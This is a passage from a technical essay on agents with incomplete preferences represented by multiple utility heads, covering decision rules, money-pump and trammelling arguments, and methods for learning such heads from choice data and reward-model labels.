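In the running example, both kinds of agent are willing to choose either option from the menu of $a$ and $c$, and either from the menu of $b$ and $c$. When all three options are available, an agent that follows maximality is still willing to choose $c$, as Expansion requires, but an agent that picks only options that are best on some head is not. An observer can therefore tell the two rules apart without knowing any scores.

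The tolerance rule discussed earlier violates Aizerman's condition. Among the jobs at (8, 3), (8.1, 2.96) and (8.2, 2.92), the agent preferred each to the one before it but had no preference between the first and the last. When offered all three, it accepts only (8.2, 2.92). If we remove the rejected job at (8.1, 2.96), the job at (8, 3) becomes acceptable. No list of utilities combined with componentwise dominance can produce this pattern of choices.

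The theorem doesn't specify how many utilities the list needs, and it covers only rankings of sure options, so it can't show whether the agent would treat lotteries correctly. It also assumes that the observer knows every option the agent is willing to choose, but in practice the agent takes only one. If it always takes the same option from the same menu, and its choices satisfy the Chernoff condition, a single utility function can explain them. What an observer learns about gaps in the agent's preferences therefore depends on the second rule.

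### Status quo, chance or a fixed weighting

Bewley proposed that the agent keep what it has unless an alternative is better. No change then lowers any head's score, so a long series of changes can't either. But the outcome depends heavily on where the agent starts. An agent that holds $c$ will refuse $a$ and $b$ forever, though it will accept an even gamble between $a$ and $b$. The rule also needs a status quo, which a new decision may not have, and it can leave the choice open even when there is one. An agent that starts at (0, 0) prefers $a$, $b$ and $c$ to what it has and still has to pick one.

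Random choice among the undominated options needs no status quo, and it lets an observer see that the agent has no fixed ranking. Thornley and colleagues train agents to choose this way. But the random choice is itself a lottery, which another choice may dominate. An agent that picks $a$, $b$ or $c$ with equal probability has expected scores of about (0.47, 0.47), which the even gamble on $a$ and $b$ dominates. Restricting the draw to E-admissible options solves this case by removing $c$, but it doesn't work in general. If $c$ scores (0.6, 0.6), all the options are E-admissible, and an equal chance of each gives about (0.53, 0.53), which is worse than taking $c$ for certain. By Evren's theorem, a random choice avoids strict dominance only if all the options it might select are tied for best under a single weighting.

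A designer can instead have the agent choose among undominated options by a fixed weighted sum of the heads. If all the weights are positive, the sum is a utility function of Aumann's kind, so the agent never selects a dominated option, and no sequence of offers can exploit it. But the dominance test then has no effect on the agent's choices, so the agent acts like a network with a single head and behaves as if its preferences were complete. Its behaviour is also complete if the heads have a fixed order of priority, with the second used only when the first is tied.

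The table shows how an agent responds to a small improvement in $a$. In the first row, $b$ is the status quo.

| Second rule | Choice from $a$, $b$, $c$ | Choice after $a$ improves to (1.01, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | $b$ | $b$ |
| Pick any undominated option at random | $a$, $b$ or $c$ | $a$, $b$ or $c$ |
| Maximise the sum of the scores | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ |

Only the last agent reacts, so under a fixed weighting, behaviour no longer shows the preference gaps that the extra heads were meant to provide. The gaps can still be useful, for example if the agent alerts a person whenever it has to use the tie-break.

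Drawing new weights for each decision is a compromise. The agent then chooses $a$ and $b$ about half the time each, and never chooses $c$. If it instead draws the weights once and keeps them, it has completed its preferences at random.

### Offers that leave the agent worse off

Some philosophers think that an agent with gaps in its preferences is open to a money pump, a sequence of choices that leaves it with less than it could have had. A money-pump argument is meant to show that an agent that violates some requirement but is otherwise rational would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face (*Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson, 2022).

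Suppose an agent assigns utilities of (8, 3) to a legal job, (8.1, 3) to the same job with a raise, and (4, 7) to a musical career. It has the better-paid legal job and can exchange it for the musical career, then exchange that for the original legal job. It has no preference at either step, so it may accept both offers and lose the raise. If it decides each time by tossing a coin, this happens with probability one quarter. An agent that keeps the status quo when it has no preference refuses the first exchange and keeps the raise.

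In the single-sweetening version, the status quo rule can leave the agent with a dominated option. The agent now starts with the original legal job, which it can exchange for music, and it can then exchange music for the better-paid legal job. An agent that considers one offer at a time refuses music and stays at (8, 3), although it could have had (8.1, 3).

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) points out that the first of these pumps is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences allow it to lose the raise but never compel it to. The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. Thornley shows that this policy doesn't require the agent to act against its preferences, provided that strict preference is transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices.

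To prove this, suppose the agent can keep $A$ or go on to a choice between $B$ and $C$. It goes on only if at least one of these isn't worse than $A$. Now suppose the agent strictly prefers $B$ to $C$, but the policy rules out $B$ because $B$ is worse than $A$, so the agent has to take $C$. By transitivity, $C$ is also worse than $A$, so the agent would never have gone on.

### Completion by contract

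*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In its example, the utility functions are represented by two people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both prefer the new one. David scores mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy 1, 2 and 3, while John scores them 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is incomparable with the other two because David ranks it first and John ranks it last. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

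The two could agree to drop these vetoes, and a simplified version shows the benefit. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. They always trade mushroom for pepperoni. The table gives the expected scores of each possible plan for the other two trades.

| Plan | David | John | Matching complete ranking |
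|---|---|---|---|
| Veto both exchanges | 2.25 | 1.75 | none |
| Accept both | 2.5 | 2 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | 2.75 | 1.5 | anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | 2 | 2.25 | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |

Accepting both exchanges is better for both people than vetoing both. They end up with anchovy equally often either way, but accepting gives them pepperoni whenever vetoing would have left them with mushroom.

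If one kind of offer is more common, John and David may need to randomize the deal. When the offer is pepperoni three times out of four, dropping both vetoes reduces David's expected score from 2.375 to 2.25, because the pair give up anchovy too often. Instead, they make a random draw in advance that removes David's veto with probability one third. They then end up with anchovy as often as they did under the vetoes, but David's expected score rises to 2.5 and John's rises from 1.875 to 2.

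Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any case where an agent prefers one state to another and a third state is incomparable with both. The third state's frequency rises continuously with the probability of moving into it and falls continuously with the probability of moving out, so the two probabilities can be set to keep that frequency unchanged while shifting the agent from the worse state to the better one. If no such trio of states exists, the preferences already fit a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that fit a single utility function are stable, because any others give the agent a reason to commit itself to a completion.

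Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps. John and David must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and each relevant offer must have some chance of arriving. John and David also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this could happen if a designer, evolution or gradient descent shaped a short-sighted agent in advance. A commenter on the post objects that contracts may cost more than they gain, and that bargainers with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. This objection is stronger for a market of separate traders than for two heads of one network, where neither head has information hidden from the other.

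The conclusion also applies only to rankings of states. It doesn't establish that the completed agent would rank lotteries by expected utility, because nothing in the argument supports the independence axiom.

### Planning instead of contracting

In a reply, Thornley argues that the post considers only one decision rule, a veto applied to each trade separately. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, reject any sequence that another dominates, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule. In the single-sweetening case, ending with the better-paid legal job dominates keeping the original one, so the agent accepts music at the first step. In the pizza example, the agent rejects the plan to veto both trades, so it makes the gain without a contract.

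Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose an agent that gives up the legal job for music has a 50% chance of then getting the better-paid legal job, and otherwise stays with music. Giving up the legal job has expected scores of (6.05, 5), while keeping it scores (8, 3). Neither option dominates, so neither choice is a mistake. Thornley adds that missing an opportunity the agent didn't know about gives it no reason to change its preferences.

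*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a similar rule formally. It builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option if it strictly prefers another, and then every option if it is indifferent between that option and one already eliminated. Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this rule to plans and adds a memory, so that the agent picks a currently acceptable plan that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier.

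Petersen proves that an agent using this rule with backward induction avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty. Strong Maximality alone doesn't guarantee this. The pizza example shows why an agent must remember its earlier position. Once it knows it has mushroom, vetoing anchovy gives expected scores of (1.5, 2.5) for David and John, and accepting gives (2.5, 2). If it has anchovy, vetoing pepperoni gives (3, 1) and accepting gives (2.5, 2). Each of these choices is acceptable by itself, but an agent that would veto in both cases is following the dominated plan.

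So an agent can avoid dominated plans without altering its preferences. It is less clear whether its behaviour still shows any gaps in those preferences. Each of the three undominated plans in the table matches a complete ranking of the pizzas, and Evren's theorem explains why. If the agent can randomise over plans, its set of plans is convex, so every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the heads. When the agent plans a single decision problem from the start, it therefore acts as if it had fixed the weights.

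Petersen discusses this worry under the name "trammelling". The reply is that the agent's preferences permitted several plans at the outset, and following one of them doesn't make the others impermissible. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have walked towards the water. Petersen also gives formal bounds for agents that haven't foreseen the structure of their decisions. No completion occurs unless new options appear, and then the number of mutually incomparable options limits how much can occur.

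A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule "frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens before the first step. Evren's theorem supports this objection for behaviour within one fully planned problem. But Petersen is right that the preferences don't determine in advance which weights the agent will act on. An agent that draws new weights for each unrelated problem will not show a single ranking across all those problems.

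The difference matters to a designer who wants the agent not to make certain exchanges. In the pizza example, an agent that accepts both exchanges swaps mushroom for anchovy, despite having no preference between them, because the swap is part of a better plan. If the designer put that gap in the agent's preferences to prevent the swap, the safeguard has failed, even though the preferences haven't changed. Thornley also concedes that such an agent would not object to someone filling in its gaps, since the completed preferences would never make it act in a way it now disprefers.

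## How can the outputs be learned from choices?

These rules are useful only if the heads produce the right scores. Few designers could write down such scores for every option, but they can collect examples of choices and train a network to reproduce them. A typical example is a menu together with the subset that someone finds acceptable, such as the three laptops out of ten that a buyer would consider. The buyer doesn't explain what is wrong with the other seven or say which of the three beats each of them. If the buyer follows componentwise dominance, no laptop on the menu dominates any of the three, and each of the other seven is dominated by at least one laptop on the menu.

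### Turning dominance into a loss

In 2020, Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier made the first direct attempt to train such a network. They used rectified linear units in the shared body and applied batch normalisation, a rescaling that steadies training, after each of its layers.

Networks like this learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that reduces a loss. Dominance is a poor loss by itself, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it as it was, so there is no direction to follow. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier therefore wrote two losses that change gradually. Let $z_{i,k}$ be the score of option $i$ on head $k$, and $C$ the chosen subset of a menu. The first loss covers the chosen options:

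$$L_{\text{PO}}=\sum_{j\in C}\ \sum_{i\ne j}\max\Big(0,\ \min_k\,\big(1+z_{i,k}-z_{j,k}\big)\Big).$$

The inner bracket falls to zero once the chosen option $j$ leads option $i$ by 1 on head $k$. The minimum picks the head on which $j$ does best against $i$, since a lead on one head is enough to stop $i$ from dominating $j$. The second loss covers the rejected options:

$$L_{\text{DOM}}=\sum_{i\notin C}\ \min_{j\ne i}\ \sum_k\max\big(0,\ 1+z_{i,k}-z_{j,k}\big).$$

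Here the sum runs over all the heads, because an option that dominates $i$ can't score lower than $i$ on any of them. The minimum selects the option closest to dominating $i$, since only one option needs to dominate $i$. When both losses are zero, the network reproduces every choice in the training data.

Because it requires a lead of 1, the loss in effect trains the network towards strict dominance. Suppose someone is offered the legal job with and without the raise and picks only the better-paid version. $L_{\text{DOM}}$ reaches zero only when that version leads by 1 on every head, including fulfilment, so training pushes up its fulfilment score even though the raise does nothing for fulfilment. A fulfilment head that responds to pay is a blend of the kind that produces false preferences.

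$L_{\text{PO}}$ also teaches the network to treat tied options as incomparable. When a person accepts two options because they are equally good, the loss still penalises equal scores and pushes them apart until each option scores higher on some head.

The loss also includes two auxiliary terms. A multidimensional scaling term keeps the distances between score vectors close to the distances between the objects' features. The other term penalises the length of each score vector. Without this penalty, adding a constant to all of a head's scores would not change the loss, so the scores could drift. The total loss is a weighted sum of the four terms.

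### One step of training

Suppose two options have scores (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3), so the network currently ranks the first above the second. For simplicity, we treat the scores as free numbers, ignore the auxiliary terms and give each of the two main losses a weight of 1.

If the person chose both options, $L_{\text{PO}}$ contains two penalties, one against each option being dominated by the other. The first option's penalty is the smaller of $1-0.3$ and $1-0.1$, which is 0.7 and comes from the first head. The second option's penalty is the smaller of $1+0.3$ and $1+0.1$, which is 1.1 and comes from the second head. Each penalty has a gradient only on the head it comes from, so a gradient descent step raises the first option's utility and lowers the second's on the first head, and does the reverse on the second head.

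If the person instead chose only the first option, $L_{\text{DOM}}$ is $0.7+0.9=1.6$. Following its gradient raises the first option's utility and lowers the second's on both heads. $L_{\text{PO}}$ adds 0.7 to the loss and moves the first head's utilities further in the same directions. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1.

| | First option | Second option | Network's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
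| Before the step | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.3) | first preferred |
| After, if both were chosen | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.4) | incomparable |
| After, if only the first was chosen | (0.7, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) | first preferred |

So the heads separate only because of menus on which someone accepts more than one option. In the two-option case, write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the first option's leads on the two heads. While neither penalty has reached zero, they add up to

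$$2-|d_1-d_2|,$$

so all that matters is how much the leads differ. Training enlarges whatever difference happens to be there at the start. Here that is 0.2, and five more steps bring the loss to zero, with scores of (0.9, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.9). Had the second head started with the larger lead, the heads would have ended up with their roles exchanged.

This also means the loss isn't convex. Leads of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give a loss of zero, but their average, (0, 0), gives a loss of 2. This is harmless with one pair of options, because either solution is correct. But with thousands of overlapping menus, the solutions reached early in training, which determine which head scores which option higher, may conflict.

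### Fourteen test problems

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the network on 14 benchmark problems from multi-criteria optimisation, in which formulas give each object a value on several objectives. For each problem, they generated 40,960 sets of ten objects, described in most cases by six features, and treated the undominated objects in each set as the chosen ones. These simulated choices contain no mistakes, so the task is easier than learning from people's choices. In each of five random splits, they used 80% of the sets for training, 10% for tuning the network's size and the weights of the loss, and 10% for testing. The network always had two utility outputs, even for problems with five objectives.

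They measured accuracy by averaging two rates, the share of chosen objects that the network selects and the share of rejected objects that it leaves out. The percentage of objects classified correctly would be misleading. If five objectives varied independently, about eight of ten objects would be undominated on average, so a network that selected everything would be right about 80% of the time. Its average of the two rates would be 50%, the same as selecting at random.

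By this measure, the network averaged above 90% on five of the 14 problems and did better than chance on all 14. Removing the multidimensional scaling term made the results significantly worse, even after retuning everything else. The network therefore relied on the assumption that objects with similar features should get similar scores, which is often reasonable but isn't part of the dominance rule.

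These results showed that gradient descent could find a useful set of heads, but the heads were far from faithful. If a network classified each object correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would classify all ten objects in a set correctly only 35% of the time. Part of the error on the five-objective problems may have been unavoidable, since two heads generally can't reproduce an order that five conflicting objectives create.

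### A probabilistic version

*Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti, 2021) keeps the dominance rule but replaces the network with Gaussian processes, one for each utility output. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It starts from an assumption about how smooth the function is, and data then narrow down the function's shape. This version needs no multidimensional scaling term.

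Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, developed the model further. They allow for people who make mistakes when two options are nearly equal. With a single utility function $u$, the probability that a person correctly ranks $o$ above $v$ is $\Phi\big((u(o)-u(v))/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how large a difference the person reliably notices. With $K$ heads, the probability that $o$ appears to dominate $v$ is the product

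$$P(o\succ v)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_k(o)-u_k(v)}{\sigma}\right).$$

Each pair of chosen options $o$ and $o'$ then contributes the factor $1-P(o\succ o')-P(o'\succ o)$, the probability that neither appears to dominate the other. Each rejected option $v$ contributes

$$1-\prod_{o\in C}\big(1-P(o\succ v)\big),$$

the probability that at least one chosen option appears to dominate it. The likelihood of the data is the product of all these factors over all menus.

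For the options at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.3), with $\sigma=0.1$, the person picks only the first with probability 0.84 and both with probability 0.16. If the person picks both, maximizing the likelihood at first reduces the first option's lead on both heads, about eighty times as strongly on the second head, where the lead is smaller. Only after the second option is ahead on the second head does it start to widen the first option's lead on the first head. $L_{\text{PO}}$ moves the two heads in opposite directions from the start.

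Swapping the heads doesn't change the likelihood, so we can't tell from the data which head represents comfort and which represents fulfilment. This rules out one standard way of approximating the distribution over utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues instead use variational inference, which settles on one of the equivalent labellings.

A small demonstration with two known utility functions used menus of three and of five options. Estimates improved as the number of menus rose from 50 to 150, but for the same number of menus they were worse with five options than with three. For a rejected option, a longer menu contains more options that could dominate it, and the data don't show which one does.

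They then repeated the comparison on ten of the benchmark problems, again with 40,960 sets of ten objects. This time both models had as many heads as the data had objectives, so the network no longer had too few. The Gaussian-process model still did significantly better. According to Benavoli and colleagues, the network often failed to find utility functions consistent even with its training data.

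### Choosing the number of heads from data

A designer who doesn't know how many criteria lie behind a set of choices can estimate the number from the data. The designer starts with one utility output and adds another as long as the model gets better at predicting choices it hasn't seen. The score for these predictions is the sum, over all menus, of the log probability that the model gives to a menu's choice after learning from the other menus. Training a new model for each omitted menu would be slow, so Benavoli and colleagues estimate the score from a single trained model by reweighting samples from it.

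The first column below is for the small demonstration, which used two true utility functions and 50 menus of three options. The other columns are for datasets whose three measured outputs served as the true utilities. In the additive manufacturing data, for example, the options are printer settings and the outputs are roughness, tensile strength and elongation. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Heads | Demonstration | Additive manufacturing | EDM | Jura | Slump | Vehicle |
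|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −16,335 | −5,646 | −11,182 | −10,754 | −12,692 |
| 2 | **−34** | −186 | −138 | −254 | −211 | −272 |
| 3 | −42 | **−152** | **−136** | **−194** | **−179** | **−174** |
| 4 | −50 | −160 | −158 | −207 | −199 | −179 |
| 5 | | −170 | −173 | −223 | −234 | −205 |

The method found the true number of outputs every time, including in all five repetitions on the datasets with three outputs. The large penalty for a single output is weak evidence for the method, because with one output the probabilities $P(o\succ o')$ and $P(o'\succ o)$ add up to 1, so the model assigns zero probability to anyone accepting both options. Comparing two outputs with more than two is more useful, and the margin there is sometimes small. On the EDM data, three outputs beat two by only 2 points.

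Extra heads did little harm to prediction in these tests. In a separate simulation with three true utilities, accuracy rose up to three heads and stayed level at four and five. A designer who is unsure how many heads to use can therefore start with a few extra.

Although the objects in these datasets were real, the program computed the choices from the measured outputs using the dominance rule, so the model's central assumption was true by construction. With human choices, the score might improve with every added head because each one fits some of the inconsistency in the choices. The method also selects the number of heads that best predicts choices among objects, but lotteries over the same objects can require far more heads.

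### Two heads for one utility

To find out why the network did poorly, Benavoli and colleagues gave it a problem with one input, $x$, and one true utility function,

$$u(x)=\cos(5x)+e^{-x^2/8},$$

for $x$ between −2.6 and 2.6. The training data were 500 pairs of options, with the better one chosen each time. With one head, the network learned a function reasonably close to the truth. With two heads, it ended at two different local optima from two random starting points, and neither was consistent with the choices. A perfect solution existed, since both heads could have copied $u$. Other network sizes and settings didn't help. The Gaussian-process model with two heads found the perfect solution, and its heads coincided.

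Their explanation is that a network's scores depend nonlinearly on its weights, which makes the scores hard to adjust. In the Gaussian-process model, the procedure optimises the scores of the training options themselves, along with other quantities, so it can move them more directly.

In this problem, only one option is ever chosen from each pair. If each option's scores could be set freely, adding a small multiple of $u$ to both heads would increase the chosen option's lead on every head in every pair, so it would reduce both main losses whenever they were above zero. Free scores therefore have no bad local optimum here, so something about the network or the auxiliary terms must prevent this improvement.

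The auxiliary terms may well be part of the problem. The function $u$ is symmetric, so $x=-2$ and $x=2$ have the same utility and should get the same scores, but the multidimensional scaling term favours scores that are four units apart. A second head makes that separation easier to achieve. For example, the network can raise one option on the first head and the other on the second, which makes options incomparable when they should be ranked. The one-head network performed adequately despite the same conflict, so this can't be the whole explanation. The settings that Benavoli and colleagues varied may also have included the weight of this term.

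The experiment can't separate these causes, because the two models differ in their loss, smoothness assumptions and optimisation method as well as in how they store scores. Training a network on the probabilistic likelihood would be a cleaner test, and Benavoli and Azzimonti note that their likelihoods also work with other kinds of model. The test would be worth doing because Gaussian processes need much more memory and computation as data grow. In its basic form, a Gaussian process model has to store and invert one matrix per head, with a row and a column for every option. For 100,000 options, each matrix has ten billion entries, although approximations can reduce this.

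Both studies used small networks on simulated choices, so their failures are weak evidence of what a large network trained on much more data would do. Research using the Gaussian-process method has continued. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses it to have a machine learn a person's hidden utilities from choices.

### Asking for more than a choice

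Later work has mostly changed what people are asked. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learned model outputs a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and the teacher compares two options under stated weights. Someone with the scores from the career example prefers law at (8, 3) to music at (4, 7) when comfort has a weight of 0.6, by 6 to 5.2. When the weight is 0.4, they prefer music, by 5.8 to 5. They never report that the options are incomparable, but their two answers together show that the ranking depends on the weights. Setting the weights to 1 and 0, in either order, would make the comparison depend on one head alone.

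This removes most of the doubt about which head represents which objective, but Drago and colleagues object that it requires more of people. A teacher has to put numbers on each objective before combining them, and someone who could do that reliably might not need a learned model.

Another approach selects the heads from a pool of reward functions instead of training them all together. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) deals with groups of people who disagree for reasons that the data don't record. It starts with a random collection of reward functions and picks from them by lexicase selection. The algorithm shuffles the recorded preferences and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the functions that do best on the current one, until a single function remains. It then reshuffles and repeats to select more functions. If one person prefers law and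 another prefers music, whichever preference comes first in the shuffle decides which kind of function survives, so the final set contains both kinds. Functions that compromise between groups tend to be eliminated, which suits a dominance rule because functions in the middle of the utility cone add little to it. But the gaps in the resulting preferences come from disagreement between people, so the method can't directly use a single person's report that two options are incomparable.

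The data can also be rankings. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) gives each item a vector of $K$ utilities and derives a partial order from the vectors. The consensus and each assessor have separate sets of vectors, so some assessors may still rank two items that can't be compared in the consensus order. The model works with the complete rankings compatible with a partial order. The career example has three, because music can come above, between or below the two legal jobs.

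### Labels for incomparability

In their 2026 paper, Drago and colleagues let people say directly that two options are incomparable. The person sees two trajectories and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The last two answers are separate because someone who accepts both options could mean either one.

Their model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With two heads on which the first trajectory leads by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the scores are

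$$\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},\qquad -\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},\qquad \alpha,\qquad \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2}\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|+\beta,$$

in the order of the answers above. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person answers "equal" or "incomparable", and $\gamma$ how sensitive the person is to conflict between the heads. Take $\alpha=\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0$. An option at (8, 4) compared with one at (6, 3) gets the answer "better" with probability 58% and "incomparable" with probability 18%. Compared with one at (5, 7), it gets "incomparable" with probability 70%.

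The model only approximates dominance. With these constants, "better" is more likely than "incomparable" whenever the loss on one head is less than about 17% of the gain on the other. With four or more heads, the model misclassifies either some clear conflicts as preferences or some options that are better on every head as incomparable, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

A more serious difficulty for a designer is that different heads can fit the answers equally well. Halving the difference between two heads while doubling $\gamma$ leaves every probability unchanged. Drago and colleagues therefore fix $\gamma$ in advance, at a value no lower than the true one. If that value is twice the true one, one learned head is 0.75 comfort and 0.25 fulfilment, and the other is the reverse. An option that gains 2 on comfort and loses 0.5 on fulfilment then leads by 1.375 on one learned head and 0.125 on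 the other, so a dominance rule ranks it higher even though the true heads disagree. This is an inner approximation, and its only errors are false preferences like this one. It suits Drago and colleagues because they want to find policies that nothing dominates. Any policy that is best under some weighting of the learned heads is also best under some weighting of the true ones, although the search misses policies that strongly favour one head. The approximation is much less suitable for a designer who wants the gaps in the preferences as a safeguard.

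With three heads, the learned set can also be rotated. Suppose we replace each head with two thirds of the sum of the other two, minus one third of itself. The sum of the leads and their spread stay the same, so the model predicts the same answers. But an option that leads by (−0.5, 2, 2) on the true heads leads by about (2.83, 0.33, 0.33) on the new ones, so the new heads give a false preference. An option that leads by (3, 0.3, 0.3) on the true heads has a lead of −0.6 on the first new head, which gives a false incomparability. The ambiguity arises because the model scores incomparability by the spread of the leads, regardless of their signs. A likelihood built on dominance, like that of Benavoli and colleagues, doesn't have this symmetry. Drago and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that four kinds of answer can determine only a limited number of heads.

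They also prove that, with two or more heads, no model that treats clear preferences, ties and conflicts sensibly can have a loss that is convex in the leads, so the non-convexity found in the 2020 loss was unavoidable. Gradient descent may therefore stop at a local optimum. Their bound on the error at such an optimum has one part that shrinks as answers accumulate and another that stays proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable". The guarantee is thus weakest for people whose preferences have the most gaps. For two heads, an algorithm can avoid the problem by solving a manageable number of convex problems, but it is not known whether this is possible for three. All of these results apply to utilities that are linear in known features, which corresponds to training only a network's final layer.

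### Objects and lotteries

In all these methods, people compare objects, trajectories or items, not lotteries. A head can therefore fit every choice and still have the wrong gaps between its scores, which, as we saw earlier, can lead to false preferences between lotteries.

Adding gambles to the menus would help. It wouldn't require a new loss, because all the losses here use only the options' scores, and a gamble's average score can take the place of an object's score. Suppose outcome $t$ scores 1 on every head and $z$ scores 0. If a person accepts an even gamble on $t$ and $z$ and rejects a sure $x$, no head may score $x$ above 0.5. If the person accepts both, at least one head must score $x$ above 0.5 and at least one must score it below. Each such answer narrows the range of possible gaps between scores. Choices between sure outcomes, however many, can't do this without further assumptions.

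The probabilistic models do make such an assumption, because they infer the size of a utility difference from how consistently the person ranks two options. Drago and colleagues then average the learned utilities over the trajectories that a policy may produce, so their results for policies depend on this assumption. But consistency may have little to do with attitudes to risk. A person might pick the larger of two almost identical sums of money every time, from which the model would infer a large difference in utility, and still be unwilling to risk anything to get the larger one.

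## How does gradient training distort the outputs?

The methods described so far learn from people who can accept several options or say that two are incomparable. Most preference data for language models, however, come from annotators who must pick one of two responses. Training on such data can merge the heads, as can other ordinary features of training, such as penalties on large weights. Merged heads can rank options that should be incomparable. Random errors in the heads have the opposite effect and hide rankings that the intended utility functions support. Researchers have measured some of these effects in trained networks, though rarely in networks built for a dominance rule. The others have only been derived from formulas or arithmetic.

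### Labels that force a choice

A reward model is a network that scores the responses of a language model. It usually learns from forced choices through the Bradley–Terry loss, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, write as

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c)-r(y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model takes $\sigma$ of the difference in scores as the probability that an annotator picks the first response.

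If a designer trains $K$ heads with this loss on the same labels, the total loss is lowest when every head fits the labels as well as possible, so training pulls all the heads towards the same scores. Applying the loss to the sum of the heads' scores doesn't help, because every way of dividing that sum among the heads gives the same loss.

If annotators without a preference pick at random, each option wins half the time, and the loss for that pair is lowest when the scores are equal. The network then scores an incomparable pair as a tie. Suppose the better-paid legal job beats the original one in 90% of comparisons, music wins half its comparisons with each, and all three pairs are equally common. The best-fitting scores put music halfway between the two legal jobs, so the model gives the better-paid job a 64% chance of beating music, and music a 64% chance of beating the original job, although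 the labels split evenly in both cases. Every head that fits these labels ranks the three careers in the same order.

An uneven split is no better, because if 70% of people pick law over music, the heads rank law higher whether the other 30% made a mistake or wanted something different. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most disagreements between annotators to causes other than simple noise, such as underspecified tasks and response style, and found that standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't account for such disagreements. If every annotator settles conflicts by the same fixed weighting, the labels fit one utility function perfectly and contain no evidence of a gap.

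Benavoli and colleagues measured how forced choices affect accuracy on their five datasets with three true utilities. Whenever the utilities disagreed about a pair, they picked the winner either by majority or by a coin toss. They trained three standard models on these labels, one that learns a single utility function and two that directly learn which member of a pair wins. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of the Gaussian-process model that allows incomparability.

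| Dataset | Incomparability allowed | Majority labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive manufacturing | 0.90 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.73–0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.79–0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.80 |

Allowing incomparability gave the best result everywhere except on Slump, where the single-utility model reached 0.93 with majority labels. That can happen if two of the three utilities nearly always agree, because the majority then follows them and one function fits the labels well. No single function can fit all the labels when majority rule produces a cycle. For example, among options with scores (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), each option beats the next on two utilities, and the last beats the first on two.

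A statistical test across the datasets, which ignored differences below one percentage point, still favoured the model with incomparability over each of the three majority-label models. But the accuracies are not quite comparable, because that model chooses among three answers for each pair and the others choose between two. If the random-label models were also tested on coin-toss labels, part of their shortfall is due to those labels being unpredictable. The experiment also provides no evidence about merging heads, since none of the forced-choice models has more than one utility function.

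A designer can keep forced choices but ask for a winner on each attribute, or collect a rating for each attribute. Each head then has its own labels, and conflicts between attributes remain visible. Multi-head reward models often work this way, with one head per attribute or rule, as *ENCORE* (2025) describes.

### Heads that move towards each other

Even with separate labels, training can pull heads towards a common direction. If the intended heads are comfort, (1, 0), and fulfilment, (0, 1), and training moves each halfway to their mean, (0.5, 0.5), they become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The network then ranks an option higher if it gains on one measure and loses less than a third as much on the other.

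When the angle between two heads is $\theta$ degrees, the network leaves a share $\theta/180$ of all directions of difference unranked. The intended heads are at 90 degrees, so the network ranks 50% of directions. When each head has moved halfway to the mean of the two, the angle is 53 degrees and the network ranks 70.5%.

| Distance moved towards the mean | First head | Loss accepted per unit gained | Share ranked |
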